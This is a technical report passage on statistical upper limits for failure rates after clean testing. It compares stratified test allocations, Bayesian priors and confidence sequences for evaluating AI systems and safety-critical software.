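When every test has passed, whoever decides on release wants to know how high the overall failure rate could still be. The rule of three gives an upper limit for a single random sample of real use. With several strata, the limit depends on how the evaluator divided the tests among them. Proportional allocation gives the lowest limit, even though it estimates rare failure rates poorly.

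Nuclear engineers face this question when they test the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The final version of this software for Sizewell B, a British power station, was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the tests were meant to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the software would fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. If a test in such a programme fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the count from zero. The strata are classes of emergency, such as loss of coolant or pump failure, each with its own frequency.

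### The joint limit

If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is the product over strata of (1 − p_h)^(n_h), where p_h is the failure rate in stratum h and n_h is the number of tests there. A set of stratum failure rates is compatible with seeing no failures if this probability is at least c, where c = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The joint limit is the highest overall failure rate among all compatible sets.

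Since 1 − p_h is at most e^(−p_h), the chance of a clean result is at most e^(−Σ n_h p_h). Every compatible set therefore satisfies

Σ n_h p_h ≤ ln(1/c).

The overall rate Σ W_h p_h can be written as Σ (W_h/n_h)(n_h p_h). Replacing each ratio W_h/n_h by the largest one gives

p ≤ ln(1/c) · max (W_h/n_h).

At 95% confidence, ln(1/c) is about 3. If the true overall rate is above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the evaluation is less than 5%, whatever the individual stratum rates are.

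In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) obtain the formula from the worst case compatible with the test results. In that case, all the failures are in the stratum with the largest W_h/n_h, which has the fewest tests for its share of use, because failures there are the least likely to show up in testing.

The formula is conservative, giving a limit above the exact one. In one of their examples, where the worst stratum had only six tests, the limit was 27% too high. With 100 tests in that stratum, the excess is under 2%. For a stratum with no tests, the formula gives infinity, but a failure rate can't exceed one, so the stratum adds its whole weight to the limit. In the running example, an evaluator who skips the sensitive category can't claim an overall failure rate below 1%, however many other tests pass.

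### Why proportional allocation gives the lowest limit

The largest ratio W_h/n_h is at least 1/n. If every ratio were smaller, each weight would be less than its stratum's share of the tests, and the weights would add up to less than one. The largest ratio equals 1/n only when n_h = nW_h in every stratum, so proportional allocation minimises the joint limit. The limit is then ln(1/c)/n, or 3/n at 95% confidence, as in the rule of three.

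The result also holds without the approximation. When no failures are seen, all strata might still share the same failure rate, in which case the probability of a clean result depends only on the total number of tests, n. The exact upper limit is therefore at least 1 − c^(1/n) for every split. Proportional allocation achieves this value because a weighted geometric mean of the pass rates never exceeds their weighted arithmetic mean.

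The split across strata stays the same when some tests cost more than others, whereas Neyman allocation changes. Certifying an upper limit U requires at least W_h ln(1/c)/U tests in each stratum h, and cheaper tests in another stratum can't replace them.

Software testers reached a similar conclusion. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, compare random testing with partition testing, in which the tester samples each stratum separately. They assume that the tester knows nothing about which inputs cause failures. Proportional allocation is then the only split guaranteed, for every program, to be at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. They measure a stratum by its number of inputs instead of its share of use, but the guarantee rests on the same inequality.

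Chen and colleagues also give a procedure for whole numbers of tests, which starts with one test in every stratum and adds each further test where n_h/W_h is lowest. This minimises the formula's joint limit at every budget, since only a test in the stratum with the largest W_h/n_h can lower that maximum. Chen and colleagues connect their result to upper limits through a formula from Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, the finest version of proportional sampling, with one test in each of n equal strata, beat random testing by only about 7.5% on average. Proportional allocation is attractive here as a guarantee, and Chen and colleagues call it conservative.

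Auditors use the same design in monetary-unit sampling, where they sample dollars instead of invoices. An invoice for $10,000 is ten times as likely to be drawn as one for $1,000, so the number of checks in each group of invoices is, on average, proportional to the group's value. If 300 randomly drawn dollars all belong to correct invoices, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the recorded value belongs to incorrect ones.

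Weighting by money can be adapted to cases where some failures are worse than others. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, extend a reliability model to include the cost of errors and compare random and partition testing using upper limits on cost-weighted performance. Let d_h be the known cost of a failure in stratum h. By the derivation above, the upper limit on the expected cost per use is then ln(1/c) times the largest W_h d_h/n_h, and the best split of tests is proportional to W_h d_h. If a sensitive failure in the running example is 20 times as costly as any other, the sensitive category should get 17% of the tests instead of 1%.

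### What the limit takes for granted

The joint limit assumes nothing about the stratum failure rates, but it requires correct deployment weights, independent tests, a judge that catches every failure, and no observed failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, sets much the same conditions for the single-sample limit, including that the test inputs have the same distribution as real ones.

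An error in a stratum's assumed weight matters most when the stratum is rare. In the main example of Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five classes in their expected proportions and give an upper limit of 0.1%. The rarest class, expected to make up 0.2% of demands, gets six tests. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the limit rises to 4%. Another 300 tests in that class would keep the limit within 2.3 times its original value if any one class turned out to be ten percentage points more common than planned. With 300 extra tests in every class, the original limit would still hold after any such error.

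The same problem appears in autonomous driving when a manufacturer enters a new city, where traffic situations occur in different proportions. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) update the weights from the vehicles' data and run more tests when the estimated risk rises above the permitted level. An AI developer whose product attracts a new group of users could recompute the joint limit in the same way, without repeating the old tests.

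Requiring zero failures also makes the test hard to pass, even for systems well below the limit. Suppose an evaluator plans just enough tests, allocated proportionally across strata, to certify a limit U at 95% confidence. A system with a true failure rate of U/4 passes less than half the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate of about U/58.

### What oversampling does to the limit

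Under Neyman allocation, ordinary use has the largest ratio in the running example. It is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times the proportional one, and so is the joint limit. Equal thirds raise it to 0.9/0.333 = 2.7 times. With 10,000 clean tests, the 95% limits are:

- 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for proportional allocation,
- 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ for Neyman allocation,
- 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ for equal thirds.

Bishop and Povyakalo interpret such an increase as a loss of "relevant" tests. A proportional sample with the Neyman split's 6,000 ordinary-use tests would have about 6,670 tests in total, including 600 of tool use and 67 of the sensitive category. The Neyman split's other 1,300 tool-use tests and 2,030 sensitive-category tests don't lower the limit.

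This is consistent with the earlier case for Neyman allocation. Neyman's rule minimises the expected squared error when the evaluator roughly knows the failure rates, whereas the joint limit has to cover every set of rates that could plausibly have produced a result with no failures. In the worst such set under the Neyman split, ordinary use fails about once in 2,000 times and the other strata never fail. An evaluator who thinks that ordinary use fails once in 100,000 times will find this far-fetched, but the calculation of the joint limit doesn't include that belief.

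The allocation also affects how tightly clean results limit each category's failure rate. After 10,000 clean tests in proportion to use, the sensitive category could still be failing 3% of the time, because it had only 100 tests. After the same number under Neyman allocation, its limit is 0.14%, while the limit for ordinary use rises from 0.033% to 0.05%. A system with the running example's failure rates has a 31% chance of earning the certificate by passing 10,000 proportional tests, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance under Neyman allocation.

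Bishop and Povyakalo criticise a model by Ehrenberger that sets the limit at ln(1/c) Σ W_h²/n_h, which resembles the variance of a stratified estimate. This formula can understate the limit when the samples are split unevenly, because the sum is the average of the ratios W_h/n_h, weighted by W_h, so it can't exceed the largest ratio and is usually smaller. In their example with the mistaken weights, the printed formula gives 0.6% (they report 0.2%), while the true limit is 4%.

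### Adding up separate limits

Evaluators who publish a limit for each category may be inclined to multiply each limit by its deployment weight and add the results. For all H limits to hold together with confidence 1 − c, a standard correction computes each one at confidence 1 − c/H. The limit for stratum h is then ln(H/c)/n_h, and the total is

ln(H/c) · Σ W_h/n_h.

This sum has the same form as the variance that Neyman allocation minimises, with W_h in place of W_h² s_h², so the best split is

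n_h proportional to √W_h,

and the smallest total is ln(H/c)(Σ √W_h)²/n. In the running example the split is 70% for ordinary use, 22% for tool use and 7% for the sensitive category. The sum of the square roots is 1.35, and its square is 1.82. The correction for three limits adds a factor of ln 60/ln 20 = 1.37, so the total is about 2.5 times the joint limit under proportional allocation. Adding the separate limits under proportional allocation would give 4.1 times the joint limit.

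The sum is so high because it assumes that the failure rate in every stratum is at its upper limit at the same time. If all three rates were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in the evaluation would be only 1 in 216,000.

The correction isn't needed when no stratum has a failure. The condition Σ n_h p_h ≤ ln(1/c) keeps each p_h at or below ln(1/c)/n_h, so all the uncorrected limits hold simultaneously, and their weighted sum is 1.82 times the joint limit. An evaluator who will report a limit for each stratum regardless of the results in the others needs the correction. In either case, the joint formula gives a smaller upper limit on the overall rate from the same data.

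### A split that serves both purposes

Before testing, nobody knows whether the evaluation will end with an estimate or a clean sheet. A defensive mixture of proportional and Neyman allocation prepares for both, since it keeps W_h/a_h, and with it the increase in the joint limit, below 1/λ. In the running example the actual increase is much smaller:

| Split | Ordinary / tool / sensitive | Joint limit relative to proportional | Variance relative to Neyman |
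|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90% / 9% / 1% | 1 | 5.2 |
| Half proportional, half Neyman | 75% / 14% / 11% | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Square root of weight | 70% / 22% / 7% | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| One-fifth proportional, the rest Neyman | 66% / 17% / 17% | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Neyman | 60% / 19% / 21% | 1.50 | 1 |
| Equal thirds | 33% / 33% / 33% | 2.70 | 1.32 |

The half-and-half mixture raises the variance by 14% and the zero-failure limit by 20%. The square-root split raises both slightly more, but it doesn't require a guess about the failure rates.

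The mixture also helps when the weights are uncertain. Suppose the sensitive category is really 2% of use and ordinary use 89%. The limit for a proportional split planned with the old weights doubles, because the sensitive category gets half the tests that its true weight calls for. The limit for the half-and-half mixture stays at 1.19 times the original proportional limit. So an evaluator who doubts the weights of the rare strata should oversample them even when the only goal is a zero-failure limit.

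### Letting prior knowledge count

One can object that the joint limit ignores prior knowledge. It depends on ordinary use suddenly failing once in 2,000 times, which looks unreasonable when ordinary use has probably worked for months. Bayesian methods take this knowledge into account. Before testing, the evaluator describes the plausible failure rates with a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine random tests that found no failures, the distribution of inputs and prior assumptions about the software.

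A convenient prior for a rare failure rate p_h is an exponential distribution with mean 1/b_h. Its density is proportional to e^(−b_h p_h). Observing n_h clean tests, meaning tests without a failure, multiplies the density by about e^(−n_h p_h), which gives another exponential distribution with mean 1/(b_h + n_h). The prior therefore has the same effect as b_h additional clean tests.

The following limits, calculated here, assume 10,000 clean tests and independent priors for the three strata. They are the levels that the overall failure rate stays below with 95% probability, in failures per million uses:

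| Prior belief | Proportional split | Neyman split |
|---|---|---|
| None (joint limit) | 300 | 450 |
| Every stratum rate between 0 and 1 equally likely | 620 | 510 |
| Prior means ten times the example's rates | 400 | 220 |
| Prior means equal to the example's rates | 170 | 44 |
| Prior means a tenth of the example's rates | 29 | 12 |

With any of these priors, the ranking reverses and the Neyman split gives the lower limit, because the evaluator already trusts ordinary use more, or at least doesn't assume that all failures occur there. The limit of 44 is below the example's true rate of 118, but a system with that rate would almost certainly have failed some of the 2,100 sensitive tests.

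The limits also depend heavily on the prior. Between the third and fifth rows, the prior means fall by a factor of 100 and the limits by a factor of 14 to 19. With prior means equal to the example's rates, the evaluator could claim a limit of 320 per million before running any tests, almost as low as the joint limit after 10,000 clean tests. With prior means a tenth as high, the limit before testing is 32 per million, and 10,000 clean proportional tests lower it only to 29, so almost all of the certificate comes from the evaluator's prior opinion.

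The split of tests can become just as one-sided. Minimising the expected overall rate after a clean result means minimising Σ W_h/(b_h + n_h), so b_h + n_h should be proportional to √W_h as far as the budget allows. The prior from the fourth row gives ordinary use 100,000 imaginary tests. The best split of 10,000 real tests is then about 5,100 for tool use, 4,900 for the sensitive category and none for ordinary use, so no test can reveal whether the evaluator is wrong about ordinary use.

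Priors that seem neutral can also mislead. Haensel and colleagues treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the expected rate in a stratum after n_h clean tests is 1/(2 + n_h). They choose the n_h to minimise the weighted sum of these rates, which gives the square-root rule again, with two imaginary tests added to each stratum. But the expected overall rate depends on how finely the evaluator divides the inputs. After 10,000 clean tests from a single population, it is about 0.01%. If the evaluator divides the population into 100 equal strata with 100 tests each, it is 1/102, or nearly 1%. The data are the same, but the 100 separate priors together amount to a firm belief that the overall rate is close to one half.

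Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe priors built from the records of similar equipment, which often give more accurate results than noninformative priors. An AI evaluator could build a prior from test results for earlier versions of the same model. However, it is difficult to decide how similar the versions are, since retraining can create failures that no earlier version had.

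In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the evaluator states only part of a prior, and the method takes the most pessimistic answer among all the priors that fit. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, discuss it for autonomous vehicles, whose developers often can't drive enough miles to support a claim by testing alone. They note that a Bayesian estimate is reliable only to the extent that its prior accurately describes what the evaluator knew beforehand.

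The simplest case shows how much a partial prior is worth. Suppose the evaluator believes with probability θ that the overall rate is at most ε, and then sees n clean tests drawn at random from real use. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit U that the evaluator wants to claim. For small rates, the remaining probability that the true rate exceeds U is

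(1 − θ)e^(−nU) / [(1 − θ)e^(−nU) + θe^(−nε)].

Suppose ε is 100 failures per million uses and n is 10,000. If the evaluator is 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate is at most ε, the upper limit with a 5% chance of being exceeded is about 175 per million. The rule of three, which uses no prior, gives 300. If the evaluator is only 50% sure, the limit is about 390, which is higher than the limit from the rule of three.

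## Confidence statements under adaptive sampling

The upper limits in the previous section hold only while no test has failed. Once a test fails, an evaluator needs an interval around the estimated rate, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the evaluator having fixed the split and the number of tests in advance, and having seen enough failures for the estimate to be roughly normally distributed. Adaptive tests for rare failures can break each of these conditions. Confidence sequences are valid without these conditions, but are wider.

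### Why ordinary intervals fail

The normal approximation is worst when the evaluator has seen only a few failures. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, give an example with two equal strata. In each stratum, 99% of the items have a value of about 0.505 and 1% have a value of zero, so the mean is one half. With 50 draws from each stratum, a t-test of whether the mean was above one half had a false-positive rate of about 35% instead of the intended 5%. This happens because 100 draws contain no zeros 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case every observed value is the same and the computed standard error is zero. The false-positive rate was still too high with hundreds of draws per stratum. Spertus and colleagues note that Neyman's 1934 paper suggested normal intervals were adequate for samples of 15 or more.

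A large total number of failures doesn't prevent the problem. With 100,000 tests under Neyman allocation, the evaluator in the running example expects 210 failures in the sensitive category, 1.9 in tool use and 0.6 in ordinary use. In a calculation done for this report, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always too low. Proportional allocation produces only 12 failures on average, and its interval is more than twice as wide, but the interval contains the true rate 94% of the time because every failure has the same weight.

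Central limit theorems for adaptive stratified estimators don't remove this difficulty. The theorem by Jourdain and Etoré, described earlier, justifies the interval

p̂ ± 1.96 Σ W_h ŝ_h / √n

for large n. But this theorem and the similar one by Morikawa and colleagues hold the failure rates fixed while the number of tests grows without limit. What matters in practice is n_h p_h, the expected number of failures in each stratum that contributes much to the variance. Expecting even ten failures in ordinary use takes about 1.7 million tests under Neyman allocation.

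The theorems also describe a single look at the results, at a time chosen in advance. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, preprint, September 2026) simulates an evaluator who compares two equally good systems, computes an ordinary 95% interval for their difference after each batch, and declares a winner as soon as the lower end is above zero. This produced a false winner in 16.38% of 10,000 simulations, compared with 2.5% for one planned look. Replacing the ordinary interval with a conservative confidence sequence produced no false winners.

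Stopping sampling once the computed standard error is small enough is a similar mistake when failures are rare. This estimate is smallest while a safe stratum has no observed failures, so the evaluator tends to stop before the first one appears.

### Betting against a failure rate

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and with the stated probability all of these intervals contain the true value. When they all do, the interval at any stopping point does too, so the evaluator can look at the results as often as desired and stop for any reason.

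Spertus and colleagues build their tests from imaginary bets, and the same idea yields confidence sequences. To test whether the failure rate could be m or higher, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that failures are rarer than that. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + b(m − X),

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and b ≥ 0 is the size of the bet. The gambler can use past results to choose b, but must keep it small enough that the money never becomes negative. If the true rate is m or higher, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

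If the gambler reaches $20, the evaluator can rule out m with 95% confidence. The upper limit is the highest rate not yet ruled out. Bets that failures are more common than m give the lower limit in the same way. For a two-sided 95% interval, the gambler must reach $40 instead of $20 to rule out a rate on either side.

Turner and Grünwald (2023) had already applied this kind of inference to stratified data in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*. They developed confidence sequences for comparing two groups within several subpopulations, as in medical studies, and let information from one subpopulation improve the test in another.

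### One pooled stream

An evaluator who needs only the overall rate can combine all strata into a single stream of scores. Hait describes the construction for comparing two systems, and for failure rates it works as follows:

1. Choose a probability a_h for each stratum, using past results only. Every stratum with a positive deployment weight needs a positive probability.
2. Draw a stratum at random with these probabilities and run one test there.
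3. Record the score Z = (W_h/a_h)X, where X is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
4. Update the confidence sequence with Z and return to the first step.

The evaluator draws stratum h with probability a_h, so the expected score, given everything seen so far, is

Σ a_h (W_h/a_h) p_h = Σ W_h p_h = p.

The probabilities cancel, even if the evaluator changes them after every test. The ordinary stratified estimate instead divides by the number of tests a stratum received, which causes the bias after an empty pilot. The average score is unbiased after any number of tests fixed in advance. If the evaluator stops because of the results, the average can be biased, but the confidence sequence remains valid.

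The evaluator must set the probabilities before seeing the result they apply to. Tests can be run in batches if the evaluator sets each batch's probabilities beforehand. The argument no longer holds if the evaluator discards a test or moves it to another stratum after seeing its result.

Drawing the stratum at random adds some variance, because the evaluator no longer controls exactly how many tests each stratum gets. The variance of one score is Σ W_h² p_h/a_h − p², which is smallest when a_h is proportional to W_h √p_h, the square-root rule for rare failures. In the running example, this minimum is less than 0.2% above the one for a stratified sample with fixed sizes. For outcomes whose averages differ more between strata, Hait describes a centred score, which subtracts from X the stratum's average so far and adds back the weighted sum of all the strata's averages. It stays unbiased, and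 in the long run its best split is exactly Neyman allocation.

### How the largest weight widens the interval

The width depends on the largest ratio W_h/a_h, which we call R, as well as on variance. A score can be as large as R, so the gambler has to bet more cautiously than on a plain pass-or-fail result. The largest safe bet is b = 1/(R − m). With this bet, n clean tests rule out rates above about 3R/n, in line with the limit for clean results in the previous section, but the gambler would lose everything after one failure in the stratum with the largest ratio. With half that bet, the gambler would lose only half the money after the same failure, but the limit after n clean tests rises to about 6R/n.

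Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages, separates the two effects. With at least 95% probability, the average of n scores from a fixed split differs from p by no more than

√(2VL/n) + RL/(3n), where L = ln 40 ≈ 3.7

and V is the variance of one score. The first term shrinks as 1/√n and the second as 1/n, so the largest ratio matters most in small samples. For the running example, where the true rate is 118 failures per million uses, the bound gives these half-widths, also in failures per million:

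| Split | R | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.0 | 418 | 106 | 31 |
| Half proportional, half Neyman | 1.2 | 285 | 58 | 15.2 |
| Neyman | 1.5 | 313 | 59 | 14.7 |
| Equal thirds | 2.7 | 480 | 80 | 18 |

Neyman allocation has the least variance in every column but gives the narrowest interval only at a million tests. At 10,000 tests, the equal split has about a quarter of the proportional split's variance but a wider interval. These figures are for a known variance and a single planned look at the data, so actual confidence sequences would be wider.

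Hait's experiments show that the effect can be in either direction. Each experiment compares two systems, checks a pooled confidence sequence for their difference after every 100 tests, and stops when the sequence excludes zero. In a simulation with four strata, sampling in proportion to the weights took a median of 1,005 tests, and the split with the least variance took a median of 805. The largest ratio for the least-variance split was 1.54.

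Hait also replayed results from PromptEval, a public dataset of language models' answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, each asked with 100 prompt templates. On this dataset, proportional sampling took a median of 305 tests and the least-variance split took 405. The largest ratio was between 1.83 and 1.90.

If the allocation across strata changes during sampling, a defensive mixture keeps R below a limit known in advance. Hait notes that some newer betting methods remain valid without such a limit.

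The choice of confidence sequence can matter even more than the split. In the four-stratum simulation, Hait also used a separate sequence for each stratum. The best split took a median of 7,980 tests with sequences that used only the range of the results, and 4,520 with sequences that adapted to the observed variance. The gap should be far larger for rare failures. In the running example, with 100,000 tests allocated proportionally and a single look, an interval based only on the range has a half-width of 0.43%, which is 36 times the true failure rate.

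### A separate sequence for each stratum

An evaluator who must report every category can maintain one confidence sequence per stratum. Each sequence covers its stratum's true rate at every sample size, so it remains valid when adaptive sampling determines the final size. As before, the evaluator must choose the next stratum from past results only. The evaluator can get an interval for the overall rate by multiplying each stratum's interval ends by its deployment weight, then adding up the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

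The best split for this interval is no longer Neyman's. Suppose that the half-width in stratum h is c s_h/√n_h, with the same constant c everywhere. The overall half-width is then

c Σ W_h s_h / √n_h.

At the optimum, one more test must reduce this sum by the same amount in every stratum. The reduction is proportional to W_h s_h / n_h^(3/2), and setting it equal across strata gives

n_h proportional to (W_h s_h)^(2/3).

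Neyman allocation minimises a sum of squared errors divided by n_h, while this rule minimises a sum of widths divided by √n_h. The power of two-thirds makes the shares more equal. In the running example, ordinary use gets 51% of the tests, tool use 24% and the sensitive category 25%, compared with 60%, 19% and 21% under Neyman allocation. The difference hardly matters here, because by this formula Neyman allocation widens the overall interval by only 1.3%, and the two-thirds split raises the variance of the estimate by only 3%. Proportional allocation, by contrast, doubles the width of the interval.

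The rule shouldn't be trusted for strata with failure rates near zero, because their intervals don't shrink as 1/√n_h until failures start to accumulate. With 51,000 ordinary-use tests, the formula puts the 95% upper limit 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ above the estimate. If none of those tests fail, which happens 60% of the time, the rule of three gives a limit of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which shrinks as 1/n_h. When every stratum's limit shrinks this way, the best split is proportional to √W_h, as in the previous section. Hait's general rule is that a width shrinking as n_h^(−β) leads to the power 1/(1 + β). Hait recommends handling strata with almost no variance separately or optimising the actual interval numerically. In the running example, ordinary use would still roughly follow 1/n_h while the sensitive category followed 1/√n_h, so no single power fits.

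### The price of local guarantees

Adding the widths makes the overall interval much wider than pooling does, because pooling lets errors in different strata partly cancel. Take J strata with equal weights and equal variances. Each gets n/J tests, so its interval is √J times as wide as an interval from n tests. The overall half-width is the weighted average of the strata's half-widths, so it grows by the same factor. The evaluator must also make all J sequences hold simultaneously, usually by allowing each only 1/J of the total error probability, which widens them further. Matching the width from pooling therefore takes at least J times as many tests.

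In the running example, the factor in width is 1.65 before the correction for three sequences, if each method uses its own best split and the 1/√n formula holds. It becomes severe with many strata. For PromptEval's 57 subjects, Hait compared Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct under three ways of weighting the subjects:

| Weighting of subjects | Median tests, 57 separate sequences | Median tests, one pooled sequence |
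|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30,385 | 305 |
| By number of questions | 23,985 | 305 |
| Extra weight on science and mathematics | 27,585 | 305 |

One test here means asking both models the same question. The separate sequences took 79 to 100 times as many tests, even with the best of six allocation rules. This roughly agrees with the theory, in which adding the widths multiplies the number of tests by 57 and dividing the error probability about doubles it again. With separate sequences, the best rule needed only 6% to 28% fewer tests than an equal split.

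The comparison exaggerates the advantage of pooling over stratified methods in general. Hait calls the separate sequences intentionally conservative when the evaluator wants only one overall figure, and didn't run sharper stratified tests. The two models came from the top of a ranking computed from the same data, and the replay drew repeatedly from stored answers. Errors were also common, at roughly 20% for one model and 30% for the other, so the factor of 79 to 100 may not hold for rare failures.

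In return, the evaluator gets an interval for every stratum and can change the weights afterwards. If the sensitive category turns out to be 2% of use instead of 1%, the evaluator can recompute the overall interval from the same stratum intervals. The guarantee covers every possible set of weights at once. With a pooled stream, the evaluator has to choose the weights before looking at the results and record the sampling probability for every test.

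An evaluator who can list a few plausible sets of weights in advance needs fewer tests, because the same tests can update one pooled sequence for each set. On PromptEval, with checks every ten tests, showing that the first model was better took a median of 185 to 205 tests for a single set of weights and 285 for all three sets together. Reporting a two-sided interval for each of the three took 445. The designs that gave the 285 and 445 figures used averages and variances from the full dataset, which a real evaluator wouldn't have.

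Sampling for several sets of weights raises the largest ratio R. For two sets, Hait shows that the smallest possible R is one plus half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the sensitive category could be either 1% or 2% of use, with the difference taken from ordinary use, the smallest possible R is 1.01, so protecting against a mistake about that share adds little to R.

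### Testing combinations of stratum rates

Spertus and colleagues keep the stratified sample but test the overall mean directly instead of adding up separate limits. To show that the overall failure rate is below U, the evaluator considers every combination of stratum rates whose weighted sum is at least U. For each combination, one gambler per stratum bets against that stratum's assumed rate, and the evaluator multiplies the gamblers' money together. The evaluator rules out a combination when this product reaches 20. Once every combination is ruled out, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below U.

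This is sharper because it doesn't assume the worst case in every stratum at once. With no failures and the largest possible bets, the product for a combination is one divided by the probability of seeing no failures under that combination, so the method reproduces the joint limit from the previous section. It also still works after failures appear.

The method comes from election audits. Officials in a risk-limiting audit check a random sample of ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot. Legal rules, for example, may require them to sample different groups of ballots separately. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) introduced an earlier test of this type and illustrated it with simulated audits modelled on Colorado.

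Spertus and colleagues simulated audits with two strata of 200 ballot cards each, in which auditors compare each sampled card with the voting system's record of it and find no errors. The winner's reported margin ranged from 2% to 50%. The bets work best when they suit the combination under test, so the team divided the range of combinations into bands and chose bets for each. With a single band, the average sample was 400 cards, the maximum the simulation allowed. The average fell to 92 cards with ten bands, 57 with a hundred and 55 with five hundred, while computing time rose from 0.3 to 99 seconds.

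The combined test generally needed fewer cards than adding separate limits, often far fewer, even though the experimenters left out the correction for using two limits, which favored the separate limits. The combined test lost its advantage when neither the bets nor the choice of stratum depended on the combination under test. In a second set of simulations, the auditors read votes directly from the ballots, and the winner's share differed by 50 percentage points between the strata. The combined test again did better with nearly every type of bet.

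Badly chosen bets can prevent the test from ever finishing. Suppose that an auditor wants to show that the mean of two equal strata is above one half, and that every item in both has the value 0.51. One combination to rule out has a mean of 1 in one stratum and 0 in the other. If both gamblers always use a bet of 0.5 and the auditor alternates between strata, each pair of draws multiplies their combined money by

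(1 + 0.5(0.51 − 1)) × (1 + 0.5(0.51 − 0)) = 0.755 × 1.255 ≈ 0.95.

Gamblers who don't adjust their bets to the combination lose about 5% of their money with every pair, so the auditor never reaches a conclusion. Adjusting the bets avoids this because the gamblers then bet nothing in the stratum where they expect to lose.

Choosing the next stratum is also harder than in ordinary estimation, because each combination has its own best choice. Spertus and colleagues found that following each of these choices separately led to unnecessarily large samples. Alternating between the strata usually did about as well as a greedy rule, which picks the stratum expected to help most against the combination currently hardest to rule out. They do not determine which rule minimises the expected number of tests.

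Their calculations show that stratification helps most when the strata differ greatly and the overall mean is close to the value under test. So for rare failures, stratification alone probably improves little on a pooled stream with the same uneven split.
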